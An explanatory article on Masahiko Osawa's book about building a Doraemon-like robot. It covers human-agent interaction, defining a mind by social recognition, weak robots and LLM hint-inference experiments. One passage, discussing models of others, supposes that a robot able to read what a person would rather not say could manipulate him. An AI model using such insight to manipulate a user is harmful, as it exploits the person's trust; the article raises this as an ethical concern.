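# Masahiko Osawa's "Seriously Building Doraemon" (2020): its argument, research plan and reception

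## The book, its author and the field of human-agent interaction

*ドラえもんを本気でつくる*, or *Doraemon wo Honki de Tsukuru* ("Seriously Building Doraemon"), is a 202-page Japanese paperback in which the artificial intelligence researcher Masahiko Osawa explains how he plans to build Doraemon, the robot cat of a much-loved children's manga. The PHP Institute published it in February 2020 as number 1216 of PHP Shinsho, its series of pocket-sized books for general readers. CiNii, the online catalogue of Japanese academic libraries, lists it under "robots" and "artificial intelligence" and records copies in 100 libraries.

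The National Diet Library's catalogue summary describes Osawa as a researcher who has built robots since primary school and who discusses the future of people and robots. According to the summary, he is now working on "mini-Dora", small prototypes named after Doraemon's miniature helpers in the manga. He draws on AI and human-agent interaction (HAI), the study and design of how people deal with machines that they treat as social beings. *心を感じるロボットをみんなでつくる* (2023), a long interview with Osawa in the magazine アド・スタディーズ (Ad Studies), ends with another description of the book. It describes the book as a plainly worded account of trial and error, from a childhood longing to the mini-Dora in the laboratory, and highlights Osawa's view of the relationship between people and AI.

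Those two descriptions support the outline of the 2020 book: the childhood robots, the pairing of AI with HAI, the mini-Dora and the stress on relationships. The details of Osawa's life, his change of mind as a student and his reasoning about intelligence come from interviews he gave in 2023 and later, so they may reflect some hindsight.

Doraemon is a cat-shaped robot from the 22nd century who travels back in time to help Nobita, a primary-school boy who is bad at lessons and sport. Fujiko F. Fujio's manga about him began in 1969 in a group of children's learning magazines. It attracted little notice at first, but became very popular after the first collected volumes in 1974 and a television series in 1979. Doraemon pulls gadgets out of a pocket on his belly, and they often make things worse. In the opening chapter of one early volume, Fujiko (1974), he gives Nobita bread that lets him memorise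 any page he presses it against. Nobita eats too much of it, gets an upset stomach and forgets everything he learned.

In tourism.jp's *We Ask AI Researcher Mr. Masahiko Osawa What Travel Will Look Like* (2025), Osawa fondly recalls how Nobita comes crying, Doraemon produces a gadget, and things rarely end well. He is impressed that the story carries on regardless. Doraemon is an odd model for an engineer, because his help keeps failing and everyone likes him anyway. His example makes it easier to see why someone might doubt that better gadgets, or better algorithms, are enough.

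### From childhood robots to a doctorate

Osawa says he has wanted to build Doraemon since before primary school, and that any reason he gave for it now would feel untrue (*Building a Truly Caring Doraemon Through Japan’s World-Leading HAI Technology*, the English version of an interview in the winter 2026 issue of Keio University's magazine). When adults laughed at the idea, he stopped mentioning it. For a while he tried to forget that he liked Doraemon, and he only began to speak openly about his wish in his fourth year at university.

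Osawa began building robots in the summer of his fourth year at primary school, at a workshop at the Shibaura Institute of Technology. He enjoyed building his robot but steered it too badly to win a fight. By his own account a bad loser, he decided to make the robot move by itself and began studying electronics intensively. He told tourism.jp that he learned to program when he reached the limits of electronic kits. At a trial day for the technical high school attached to the Tokyo Institute of Technology, he asked for mechanical engineering but lost the draw for places and was placed in the computer science session. He came away thinking that computer science might be how to build Doraemon. He attended the school, where he started as the weakest student in his class and finished at the top of it in 2011.

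Osawa entered Keio University that spring and found it unsettling. He told Ad Studies that he went out to karaoke with other new students and watched them get excited over songs he had never heard. Doraemon fits in among people and everybody loves him, so Osawa wondered whether anyone would accept a Doraemon made by someone whose tastes and values were so far from their own. He responded by banning himself from science and technology, except for compulsory classes, until the end of his third year. He joined student clubs, volunteered with children and worked in a department store. This strange preparation for building a robot makes sense only if other people's acceptance is one of the requirements. Osawa later defined Doraemon as a robot that people accept as Doraemon.

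He came back to technology in his fourth year and joined a research laboratory. In August 2014 he founded a young researchers' group for "whole brain architecture", which uses the brain's organisation as a guide for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the broad range of intellectual tasks people can. The group grew out of a study group led by the AI researchers Hiroshi Yamakawa and Yutaka Matsuo, and attracted specialists in neuroscience, psychology and design. Osawa's profile in Ad Studies gives it about 2,500 members, while the one in tourism.jp gives it 2,600 and calls it Japan's largest AI community. Neither profile reports how many members are active. Osawa told tourism.jp that before founding the group he had wanted to be the cleverest person in the field and to silence the people who had brushed him off. He came to think that nobody could learn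 everything Doraemon would need, and that he would have to work with others.

The book appeared while he was a doctoral student. He completed his doctorate on AGI at Keio in March 2020, and says that nobody else in Japan has taken a degree in that field. In April he became an assistant professor of information science at Nihon University, where he has directed the Research Institute for the Next-Generation Society (RINGS) since December 2020. He has been an associate professor since 2023.

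### The talk that changed his mind

Osawa's first laboratory worked on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. He describes its aim as making intelligence through the power of programming. Keio also had an HAI laboratory, which he looked down on. He thought its members were playing around with toy-like robots and not making intelligence.

Then he went to a symposium on AI on the Keio campus. The speakers included Yamakawa, the Osaka University roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro and Michita Imai, a Keio professor who studied interaction and intelligence. Listening to Imai, Osawa began to suspect that interaction might be the essence of intelligence. He told Ad Studies that the symposium took place around the start of his master's course. The English Keio text gives the same date, but the Japanese original, 塾's *日本が世界に誇る「HAI」のテクノロジーで人に寄り添う「ドラえもんを本気でつくる」*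 (2026), puts it in his undergraduate years. He moved to Imai's supervision in the second year of his master's course and stayed until his doctorate.

Until then he had assumed that intelligence sits inside a computer or a robot, so that the way to build Doraemon was to improve what was inside. His new idea rested on the premise, which he set out for Ad Studies, that intelligence exists only in combination with an environment. A naked human being in outer space or the deep sea cannot stay alive, let alone act as an intelligent system. A Japanese speaker who knows no English can barely communicate abroad, though people there will still recognise an intelligent being. Osawa concludes that a system should not count as intelligence where it cannot function as an intelligent system. Anyone who equates intelligence with the program has to disagree, because the program stays the same in every environment.

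I'​t is not clear that these examples carry the conclusion.

The examples of the naked astronaut and the traveller do not settle where intelligence is located. One could just as well call the astronaut an intelligent being in a place where intelligence is no use, just as a pianist without a piano is still a pianist. The traveller will pick up some English in time, and the capacity to do so was in the traveller's head from the start. The examples do support a more modest point, which is probably all Osawa needs. The same program can be useful in one setting and worthless in another, and an engineer who studies only the program will not foresee the difference. For a robot companion, the most important part of the environment is a person, so Osawa decided to study Nobita and Doraemon together.

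Imai seems to have had this effect on more than one student. Hirotaka Osawa, a Keio researcher in the same field who did not write the Doraemon book, tells a similar story in Keio University's *The Potential of Communication Agents*. He arrived wanting to work on neural networks, and Imai steered him towards the unpredictable things that happen when AI meets people. Robovie, a robot in the laboratory, persuaded him. When someone held out their arms and asked for a hug, it came up to them and said "I love you!" He was deeply moved even though he knew how the mechanism worked. This is only one man's reaction, but it illustrates what the HAI laboratory was studying with its toys, a response that nobody could have predicted by inspecting the robot alone.

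### Judging a robot together with its user

Hirotaka Osawa also gives the clearest definitions of the field. His Keio University staff profile, *OSAWA Hirotaka*, defines HAI as research that designs interactions with artificial systems that people recognise as social beings. *Human-Agent Interaction and Imagination Expanding Society* (Hirotaka Osawa, 2025) defines an agent as the opposite of a tool, an artificial system from which people expect, knowingly or not, the kind of social interaction they have with one another. Robots, on-screen characters, social media bots and chatbots can all be agents in this sense, depending partly on what people expect of them. Many AI developers instead use the word for a program that carries out tasks on its own.

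Researchers in Japan have held an annual HAI symposium since 2006, and an international conference began in 2013. Both Osawas describe Japan as a leader in this kind of work, though neither is a neutral judge. The conference has extended the field beyond Japan, with meetings in Spain, South Korea, New Zealand and elsewhere.

AGI is a standard for the machine alone, based on how many human intellectual tasks it can do, whereas Masahiko Osawa, in his HAI work, treats the robot and the person as one system and assesses how well they do together. His favourite illustration in Ad Studies is a litter-bin robot by the roboticist Michio Okada. The bin has no hand and cannot pick up litter, but when it wriggles helplessly near rubbish, children come over and help by putting the litter in. With their help, the robot does its only job without the arm, camera system and grasping software that a self-sufficient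 cleaning robot would need.

Hirotaka Osawa's projects also give priority to what happens around the machine. At a primary school in Tsukuba, children typed in a book they wanted to recommend, and a robot presented it for them with gestures and facial expressions. He was pleased to see older children teaching younger ones how to use it. He is also developing a system in which pupils learn by teaching an agent. He says this agent should be slightly less clever than the pupil, although that would be a defect on a scale of stand-alone ability.

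Involving people appeals to Masahiko Osawa partly because, as he told Keio University, it lowers the technical hurdles to building a robot that people can see as a companion with a heart. If he is right, a convincing Doraemon could arrive well before a machine that can do everything the cartoon robot does. But Okada's bin, which has no hands, works only where there are children who feel like picking up a can for it. Human help is also limited to what the people present can do. Nobita turns to Doraemon for things he cannot manage himself, so some of the ability has to come from the machine.

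## What would make a robot Doraemon, and what would give it a mind

Anyone who sets out to build Doraemon needs a way to tell when the job is done. Osawa's answer starts with the character's head and ends with a claim about minds in general. In the version he gave Ad Studies in 2023, the argument has four premises:

1. People picture Doraemon differently, so a robot built to any fixed specification will be wrong for somebody.
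2. Builders should therefore define Doraemon by social recognition: a robot is Doraemon if people accept it as Doraemon.
3. The same kind of definition suits having a mind.
4. Intelligence exists only together with an environment, so the thing to design is Nobita and Doraemon as a pair.

The idea of social recognition goes back to the 2020 book. Ayu Iida and Osawa (2025) cite the book and Osawa's 2020 doctoral thesis for the term in *社会的承認によって定義された心がある AI* ("AI with a mind, defined by social recognition"). The poll and the smartphone example below come from the 2023 interview.

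### A hard head or a soft one

Osawa once asked on Twitter whether Doraemon's head should be hard or soft. About 60% of those who answered wanted it hard and 40% wanted it soft. Following the majority would have given four in ten of them a Doraemon that didn't match the one they had in mind. Osawa told Ad Studies that Doraemon has lasted across generations and cultures while people held quite different images of him. He took this as a reason to give up on writing a specification for Doraemon.

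Osawa calls the specification approach definition by functional requirements. In Iida and Osawa's formal version, an engineer picks a label Y and lists functions for it, and an artefact x is Y if it performs every function on the list. This suits engineering well because each new function brings the goal closer. Under social recognition, x is Y if every subject believes that x is Y. Osawa's everyday example is friendship. People are friends because they think they are, and nobody checks whether a person sends a message once a week and helps out in a crisis before calling that person a friend.

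The poll gives Osawa less support than he needs. A specification can leave the head's details unspecified, as a definition of "chair" leaves out the colour, and most of the people who disagreed about the head would presumably agree that Doraemon is a robot cat who lives with a boy and tries to help him. The poll therefore counts against a complete blueprint, but not necessarily against a short list of requirements. A better reason to define Doraemon by social recognition is that a robot might meet every requirement on the list and still leave people unmoved.

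Friendship also takes more than one person's acceptance. Suppose a man finds out that an old friend was only ever after his money. He will probably say that they were never friends, rather than that the friendship ended when he found out. He had accepted the other man completely, but he was mistaken in thinking they were friends. Iida and Osawa partly allow for this by putting "mutually" in brackets when they say that thinking you are friends makes you friends. But if friendship has to be mutual, the robot must think something too.

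### From Doraemon to minds

In an interview with Ad Studies, Osawa argued that no list of functions will ever settle whether something has a mind. There is no organ called the mind, he said, and nobody claims that one region of the brain is the mind. People are sure they have minds but cannot prove it, and they already credit themselves and one another with minds through social recognition. His group therefore works by the rule that something has a mind if everyone accepts that it does.

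The Japanese word *kokoro* covers both "heart" and "mind". In the 2026 塾 interview, Osawa says that the essence of the intelligence Doraemon needs lies in *kokoro*. Keio University's English version is more cautious, with only the claim that Doraemon-like intelligence "could be closely tied" to a heart. The ambiguity matters because *kokoro* can refer to whether people find a robot warm-hearted, which is a reasonable engineering goal, or to whether the robot has any experiences of its own, which is a harder question.

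The argument is most open to objection here. Doraemon is a fictional character, so being accepted as Doraemon may be all it takes to be him. But having a mind does not seem to depend on whether others accept that you have one. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors doubted that newborns could feel pain. Those doctors were wrong, and would still have been wrong if everyone had agreed with them.

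Osawa can reply that he is choosing a target and leaving the metaphysics alone. He told Ad Studies that his scheme was the best he could manage for now. Iida and Osawa open their paper by remarking that papers promising AI with a mind are mostly dubious, because nobody has said in engineering terms what would count as success. They can at least measure social recognition, but by that standard "this robot has a mind" means much less than most people would take it to mean.

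### Dropping, swiping and answering a phone

To explain what people are doing when they sense a mind, Osawa draws on the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Osawa explained them to Ad Studies using a smartphone as an example.

For Osawa, to sense a mind in something is to be able to predict and interpret it through the intentional stance, which means crediting it with beliefs and aims. Using a phone can involve this stance and two others. Someone who lets go of the phone expects it to fall, and this prediction from the laws of nature is the physical stance. Someone who swipes the screen expects the next page to appear because they have learned a rule about how the device works, though they could not say much about capacitance or the movement of electrons. This is the design stance. When a friend calls, the user takes the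 intentional stance: they stop thinking about circuits and rules, wonder what the friend wants, and say hello.

Osawa sees a practical advantage in it. New AI technology puts people off, but a new employee who says "pleased to meet you" hardly does, even though both are unfamiliar. People assume that the newcomer's mind works roughly like their own. The assumption may be wrong in detail, but social life would be impossible if people had to understand each other's minds fully before interacting. Osawa also describes grandparents who are baffled by a smartphone until a grandchild offers to practise with them. He wants machines that can take the grandchild's role.

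The phone call is not quite an example of a machine with a mind, though, because the intentions belong to the friend at the other end. Taking the intentional stance towards something is also different from believing that it has a mind in any rich sense. Dennett's favourite case was a chess computer, whose next move is easiest to predict by assuming that it wants to win. Many players do this without believing that the computer cares about losing. Iida and Osawa make a more cautious claim than the one in the interview, suggesting only that the two states may have something in common.

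### The bin that cannot pick up litter

Michio Okada's litter-bin robot is a better test, because there is no friend on the line. Okada (2022), also writing in Ad Studies, traces the idea to an accident. His group wanted robots for studying communication but knew little about building them. When they took their clumsy early machines to children, the children lost patience and began looking after the robots. Okada has since spent about twenty years on "weak robots", which leave part of the job to the people nearby. He calls this subtractive design, in contrast to the usual practice of adding more functions.

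The bin has no arm. Adding one would take a great deal of machinery, which Okada compares to that of a mission collecting minerals on Mars. His group let the bin totter about near children playing in an open space, until they began to wonder what it was and whether it was looking for rubbish. When a child worked out that it was and dropped some in, the bin bowed slightly. The child did the seeing, judging and gripping, so the robot only had to move about, look as though it wanted something, and acknowledge the help.

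The phrase "look as though it wanted something" again describes the intentional stance. Okada makes the connection himself when he describes another of his robots, which tries to hand out tissues in the street. It holds one out at the wrong moment, then pulls its hand back as if shy. An elderly woman stopped and matched her timing to the robot's, and Okada says she was helping it give the tissue more than she was receiving it. A third robot tells folk tales and forgets important words. When it can't remember why the old woman went to the river, the children shout that she went to do the washing.

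These cases support most of what Osawa wants from his fourth premise, and he does not need the disputed claim that intelligence cannot exist without an environment. If being Doraemon means being accepted by people, that is reason enough to include those people in the design.

It is less clear that the children sense a mind. Okada grants that they may simply be playing with a novelty, though he thinks he sees something more, a feeling of "we did it". In his article, he doesn't compare how children respond to the bin with how they respond to an ordinary bin on wheels, or with how they respond a month later, when they have got used to it. People also help things they don't think have minds. Okada mentions that owners move chairs out of the way of a struggling robot vacuum cleaner, and most of them wouldn't take this as evidence that it has a mind.

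Weakness has its limits as a design principle too. Okada suggested to an engineer at a carmaker that a self-driving car might admit when it was unsure of itself. The engineer rejected the idea immediately, because carmakers sell trust. Okada's own analogy for subtractive design shows a similar limit. He compares it to the hollow in a block of instant noodles where the customer can put an egg, but notes that people enjoy adding toppings because the noodles are already well seasoned. Doraemon probably falls somewhere between the bin and the car in how reliable he needs to be. A clinical psychology paper, *The sincerity of care giver learned from the comic "DORAEMON"*, argues that he can empathise with an underachiever like Nobita because he is not a well-made robot himself. But Nobita also depends on Doraemon's gadgets.

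### ELIZA and the case for a good illusion

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched for keywords in what users typed and turned their sentences back into questions. It had no model of the user or of anything else. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write it for months, tried it and soon asked him to leave the room. He was alarmed that such a simple program could have this effect. If people can accept a few pages of text-matching rules in this way, then we seem to learn hardly anything about a machine from their acceptance of it, though we may learn something about people.

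Language models have made the worry more pressing. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes an instinct to infer mental states in anything that can converse. It argues that this instinct leads people to misunderstand language models, and observes that it is also the source of the models' popularity.

Dennett offers Osawa a partial defence. On his view, having beliefs just means being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great variety, and there is no further fact about whether the beliefs are real. ELIZA fails this test because, although people adopt the stance towards it, a user who expects the program to remember a dead brother, or to notice a contradiction, will soon find the predictions failing. Osawa's own formula could include the same test, because it refers to being *able* to predict and interpret. Social recognition as he defines it does not, because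 it counts what people believe, regardless of whether their predictions come true.

Adding that test would exclude ELIZA, but perhaps not today's language models, which hold up under far longer questioning. Dennett also thought that getting people to take the intentional stance toward a machine could be harmful. In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, he called AI systems that pass for people "counterfeit people" and wanted the law to punish those who make them. That objection would not apply to Doraemon, because nobody would mistake a robot cat for a human.

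Some philosophers of robot ethics offer another defence. John Danaher argues that behaviour is the only evidence anyone has of another person's inner life, so a robot that consistently behaves like a being with moral standing should get the same standing. He has defended friendship with robots on similar grounds. By this reasoning, the false friend's behaviour revealed that he was false, and a robot whose behaviour never does so leaves no more room for doubt than a lifelong friend. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel go further, holding that moral standing grows out of the relationships people have with a thing and that it is a mistake to demand proof of its inner properties first.

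Coeckelbergh and Gunkel give Osawa limited help, because they explain why someone might owe a robot consideration but don't show that it has a mind. Danaher's argument is closer to what Osawa needs, but it is weaker for a robot engineered to seem to have a mind. A friend's behaviour is good evidence of a mind partly because nobody designed the friend to produce it. Osawa's group is trying to find out which behaviour makes people sense a mind, and then to build a robot that behaves that way. The better they get at this, the weaker the robot's behaviour becomes as evidence that it has a mind.

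Iida and Osawa recognize part of the problem, writing that if only human opinions count, how the AI works inside makes no difference. They therefore propose that the AI must also be convinced that it has a mind, which would require some proper way for it to form that belief. This rules out an AI that only acts as if it has a mind only if someone can say what a proper way is, because a program that just prints "I have a mind" is even easier to write than ELIZA.

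### When people do not agree

The poll on Doraemon's head also raises a problem for the definition Osawa based on it. If 40% of people want a soft head, it seems unlikely that everyone will accept a robot with a hard one.

Osawa polled people on what the robot should be like, but the definition depends on what they would accept as Doraemon, which can differ from what they prefer. When Wasabi Mizuta replaced Nobuyo Oyama as Doraemon's voice on Japanese television in 2005, after Oyama's quarter-century in the role, a viewer could miss Oyama badly and still recognize the character. Similarly, people who would vote for a soft head may well accept a hard-headed Doraemon after living with it for a year.

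The definition requires every subject to say yes, but some people will still say no. Iida and Osawa admit that this requirement is unrealistic and offer two ways to relax it. Under one, the robot qualifies if everyone believes in it from some point after they begin interacting with it. This allows time for first impressions to change and for the novelty of Okada's bin to wear off. But it also means no test can be final, since somebody may change their mind later.

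The other option restricts the community. If everyone in community *c* believes that x is Y, then x is Y in *c*. This seems fine for Doraemon, and it fits Osawa's statement to Keio University that each person has their own image of Doraemon and that he does not expect to finish a single version the whole world agrees on. It is much stranger for minds, because a robot could have a mind in one school and lack one in the school across the road without itself changing. A single pupil who disagreed could also deprive it of its mind, unless the others redrew the community to exclude that pupil. A threshold such as 90% would be easier to apply, but Osawa has already rejected majority voting for something as minor as the head.

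Iida and Osawa asked 13 people aged 21 to 24 to read twelve short exchanges and rate the AI in each from 1 (a mere machine without a mind) to 7 (close to a human being with one). In some exchanges, a person says they plan to drink that evening and the AI advises against it. In one version, it points out that there is a health check the next day. In another, it says that it wants the person to stay healthy and that they have been drinking too much lately.

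Replies that expressed a wish scored higher in all three situations tested. But the researchers' prediction was more specific: people would sense more of a mind when the AI seemed to reason in the same way as the person it was talking to. The results did not support this, and in one situation they showed the opposite. The replies with wishes were also longer, and some readers found their logic mechanical. Iida and Osawa acknowledge that a study of thirteen people reading text cannot settle much. They also raise the possibility that "do you sense a mind?" is too vague a question to answer. They recognise that this could be a serious problem for the whole approach, which uses a definition based on what people believe.

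### Whether an accepted companion does any good

A robot might win everyone over and still be bad for them. The manga sets a more demanding standard, that a good companion should leave someone better able to manage without it. In a 1974 story, Doraemon has to return to the future, and Nobita fights the local bully alone so that Doraemon can leave without worrying about him.

Okada thinks weak robots pass a test of this kind. Drawing on self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation, he says people do well when they feel free, capable and connected to others. Children who choose to help the bin, succeed, and do it together get some of each feeling. His evidence is that the children looked pleased, which is encouraging but shows only a short-term effect.

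Far more data exist on chatbots. In *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026), Gault reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

That link is a correlation. Chatbots may crowd out human company, loneliness may lead people to chatbots, or something else, such as a move to a new town, could cause both. The survey does suggest that most companion users have close human friends. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, and even if the remaining 7% all had AI companions, roughly four in five companion users would still have had such a friend.

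These young people were mostly using software that answers whenever they want and needs nothing from them, which is almost the opposite of Okada's bin. So the survey cannot show whether a Doraemon built on Osawa's principles would make people more or less lonely. To find out, researchers would have to measure people's loneliness, give the robot to some of them and not others, and measure it again after the novelty had worn off.

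## The research plan, from small robots to 2044

Osawa plans to build a robot with a mind without writing any program called "the mind". He told Ad Studies in 2023 that he could never have reached this plan while he thought of a mind as something to install in a robot. The plan has three steps:

1. Build a robot in which people sense a mind.
2. Work out how people come to sense a mind, and program the robot to sense minds in people the same way.
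3. Have the robot apply that process to its own behaviour, so that it senses a mind in itself.

Iida and Osawa give a more technical version, which they trace to two papers from 2024, one with a title that translates as "Can Large Language Models Become Doraemon?" In this version, researchers watch people respond to the robot and use what they learn to build a model of others, the part of a program that estimates what another person thinks, wants or means. They put this model into the AI and then reuse it as the AI's model of itself.

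Osawa sets no pass mark for any of the steps. The tests in this table are what a sceptical engineer might ask for.

| Step | Input | Output | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People sense a mind in the robot | The robot's looks and behaviour | People's belief that it has a mind, and an account of how they formed it | Compare it with a similar robot that lacks the key behaviour, once the novelty has gone |
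| The robot senses minds in people | A person's words and actions, and the situation | An estimate of what the person believes, wants and intends | Ask the person, or see what they do next |
| The robot senses a mind in itself | A record of its own behaviour | A belief that it has beliefs and wishes | See whether it predicts its own behaviour better than an observer can |

The plan is weakest where the robot turns from interpreting other people to interpreting itself. If people sense a mind in the robot, and the robot applies an accurate copy of their process to its own behaviour, it will also conclude that it has a mind. The same copy might well attribute a mind to Okada's litter bin too. The robot's belief about itself adds no new evidence, because if people were mistaken about the robot, it will be mistaken for the same reasons.

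Iida and Osawa defend the reuse by pointing out that people assume others think roughly as they do. Someone reasons "I would feel this way, so she probably does too", or sees a trick work for a colleague and tries it. People do this even with dogs and cats. They never learn to think like a dog, however long they live with one, so they ask what its behaviour would mean in a human. But except for the colleague's trick, these are examples of people using their own minds to understand others, whereas Osawa's robot has to use what it learns about other people to understand itself.

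Some evidence from developmental psychology supports the inward direction. In the 1980s Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington showed young children a sweet box that turned out to contain pencils. Many three-year-olds wrongly expected another child to know about the pencils, and wrongly said they had expected pencils themselves. This suggests that people may use one ability to understand both themselves and others. It doesn't show that using this ability gives anyone a mind, since the children presumably had minds already.

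Osawa (2022) also considers a less one-sided arrangement in *エージェントが個人の性格へ高速かつ高精度に適応できる3段階他者モデルの構築*, a report on a research grant. He suggests that a model of oneself and a model of others could help each other learn, much as sharing someone's feelings and reasoning about them may do in human empathy. A robot built this way could at least discover that it differs from the people around it. His group was still designing the system when he wrote the report.

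### Mini-Dora and other simple machines

In the manga, the mini-Dora say little besides "dora dora", so others have to guess the rest. Ad Studies printed a photograph of a robot under development in Osawa's laboratory, and Keio University has a photograph of a "communication robot" that he built with younger students. Neither caption identifies the robot as a mini-Dora or explains how it communicates.

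A limited robot fits Osawa's early approach to language. He told Keio University that he at first avoided natural language in his research because he felt it might obscure the essence of intelligence. If a robot speaks in full sentences, it is hard to know whether people are responding to the words or to something else about it. With a robot that can only make a noise and move, researchers can change the timing of a movement and see whether people interpret it differently. Such a robot also invites people to fill in what it leaves out. In experiments with robots that omit parts of their sentences, people ask more questions and go into more detail.

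A recent experiment from outside Osawa's group shows that a machine may need very little. In *Enryo as Considerate Action-Refraining*, Kawai, Fuse and colleagues (2026) had twenty students play a computer game in pairs, with a program controlling a third player. The three players moved baskets to catch 15 falling apples. The team gained 100 points for each catch and lost 100 for each dropped apple or collision between baskets. One version of the program always headed straight for the apple. The other stopped if a human was closer and shuffled back and forth until it was the closest.

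People saw the shuffling as *enryo*, the Japanese term for holding back out of consideration for others. They found this version more human-like and likeable, and the impression of *enryo* was associated with people taking more initiative themselves. Because the game's baskets had no faces or voices, people must have been responding to their behaviour. But the considerate version also avoided collisions, so players may have liked it partly because it was a better teammate. The result is encouraging for Osawa's plan because people read consideration into a program that only compared distances. It is also slightly awkward, because it means a robot can make a good start on the first step without any of the mind-reading that the second requires.

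Osawa's own group has studied equally modest machines. His 2022 grant report lists conference papers on people's impressions of a talking air purifier, on what makes a moving ball seem alive, and on whether watching videos with an agent eases loneliness. His report to Nihon University for fiscal 2024 describes a problem that any robot companion will eventually pose, that it may leave a bad impression when it stops. A child who has accepted a robot as a friend will probably mind how it switches off. The group considered having the agent's soul leave the robot's body before the body shuts down.

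### Modelling a person from little data

Before Osawa turned to language models, his group tried to build models of other people that could adapt quickly to an individual. Machine learning often needs far more examples than one person will patiently supply. His 2022 grant report proposes starting with a model of the average person and adapting it into models of several typical personalities. The program would then represent a particular individual as a weighted mixture of those types. A robot meeting Nobita would only need to work out which mixture best described him.

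The group tested part of this scheme with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. The program adapted to three simple, hand-built personalities. Real people don't fit types so neatly, so the program also has to detect when someone fits none of them. To do this, the group tried representing data in hyperbolic space, where the available room grows rapidly with distance from the centre. They expected familiar categories to spread towards the edge and unfamiliar data to collect near the middle, and the results broadly matched. Unfamiliar data also tended to be easier to detect this way than in ordinary Euclidean space. The group planned to use this representation to choose between personality models but had not yet done so.

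In *HAIにおける「他者モデル」の限界とアップデートへの見通し*, Tetsuya Matsui (2023) doubts that models of others are a sound basis for the field. He argues that research based on them fits poorly with real interaction, has trouble with the difference between synchronous and asynchronous exchanges, and raises ethical problems. The first objection applies to the prisoner's dilemma test, in which the other player has only two possible moves. The ethical worry will grow if the research succeeds, because a robot that can tell what Nobita would rather not say could manipulate him as well as comfort him.

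### Language models and the art of taking a hint

Osawa changed his mind about natural language when he saw large language models, the programs behind systems like ChatGPT. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language, and he told Keio University that they capture something fundamental about intelligence. He now wants to combine their language ability with his work on the heart, and says he will adopt later technologies if they help.

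His group's main attempt to combine the two deals with unstated meaning. In Kyoto, a host may praise a guest's watch to hint politely that it is time to leave. A guest who starts talking about the watch has understood the words but missed the hint.

In *大規模言語モデルの性能に伴って向上しない意図推定能力は認知モデルと統合することで向上する*, Iida and Osawa (2026) describe a three-part model of how a guest might handle such a remark. The first part estimates what the host intends from the host's words, beliefs and wishes. The second combines that estimate with the guest's own beliefs and wishes to form the guest's intention. The third turns that intention into a reply.

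The group compared three ways of using a language model:

- **LEC ("LLM Embedded in Cognitive Model")** places the language model inside the model of others. An ordinary program runs the three parts in order and uses the language model to carry out each one.
- **CEL ("Cognitive Model Embedded in LLM")** does the reverse. A single prompt describes the whole process in words, and the language model has to follow it.
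- **The comparison system** gives the language model the same beliefs and wishes, but no description of the process.

The original experiment, which the group published in 2024, used ChatGPT and three situations: the Kyoto host, a person too proud to admit their feelings, and a manager who avoided giving a direct order for fear of a harassment complaint. The comparison system responded to the literal words and failed to take the speaker's state of mind into account. LEC in particular produced natural replies that did. Osawa's report for fiscal 2024 also records a performance gain for LEC. In August 2024, Iida and Osawa acknowledged that three situations were very few and proposed a database of situations for larger tests.

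Their 2026 paper reports a larger trial, though it covers only the Kyoto remark. They ran each of the three systems on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 with ten combinations of settings, and repeated each test ten times, which produced 900 replies. Iida judged whether each reply contained words that showed an understanding of the hint, and the researchers discussed difficult cases.

Without the model of others, newer language models did not reliably outperform older ones. GPT-4.1 scored below the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at every setting, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.2 both reached a best success rate of 60%. CEL did badly on GPT-3.5 Turbo, probably because the prompt was too long for it, but much better on GPT-4.1. Except for CEL on GPT-3.5 Turbo, both LEC and CEL outperformed the comparison system.

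A rate of 60% means six successes in ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. LEC's lead is more convincing than any single score because it held across many settings. However, all 900 replies concern one host and one watch, so the trial can't show how well LEC handles hints in general. Iida and Osawa report similar results with prompts in six languages, and their automated scoring agreed with their own judgements. They have not yet tested language models from other companies.

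LEC also has an advantage that may have little to do with modelling minds, because it makes the language model work out the host's intention before replying, while the comparison system can answer straight away. OpenAI lets users adjust some of the settings in this trial on GPT-5.2 only when step-by-step reasoning is off, so the comparison system probably ran without it. A fairer comparison would use the same language model with reasoning turned on, or with a simple instruction to consider what the host means. If that did as well as LEC, the benefit would come from reasoning before replying, and LEC's particular model of others would matter less. All three language models are also old by late-2026 standards.

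The experiment also leaves out the most difficult part of taking a hint, which is working out what the host wants. The researchers told every system that the guest had been there for two hours and that the host wanted him to leave. A real guest has to infer the host's wish from the remark, the hour and perhaps a glance at the door. Iida and Osawa list this as future work. *Dialogue AI Responsive to Human Mental States* (2025), an entry in the public grant database KAKEN, describes a project by Osawa that runs until March 2027 with a budget of 4.81 million yen, or roughly 30,000 US dollars. He plans to extend the model of others, combine it with language models more effectively, and make the tests larger and more automatic.

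### Whether language models undermine Osawa's argument

Language models seem to be a problem for Osawa's approach, which puts relationships before capability. Their developers largely ignored the approach behind Okada's bins and concentrated on improving the program with more data and computing power, yet people happily talk to these models for hours. Osawa had avoided language for fear of missing the essence of intelligence, but later decided that language models had captured some of it.

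This counts against a strong version of his position, in which researchers must understand interaction before they can build a convincing partner, but not against his more modest claim that a companion's success depends on the person as well as the machine. Nobita needs a Doraemon who can talk, and language models supply that ability, which Osawa's early robots lacked. These models learned from an enormous record of people explaining things, arguing and consoling one another, which is different from getting to know one boy over several years.

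In an invited talk in July 2026, Natsuki Oka argued that language models have become good at fluent interaction, but that fluency alone doesn't make interaction trustworthy. In *Theory of mindのベンチマーク指標は対話能力と関係があるのか？* (March 2026), Iseno, Ohashi and colleagues tested seven language models on six dialogue tasks and three measures of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. Dialogue scores correlated with theory-of-mind scores, most strongly when the theory-of-mind tests took the form of conversations or asked directly about someone's beliefs. With only seven models, the correlation may just mean that better models are better at most things.

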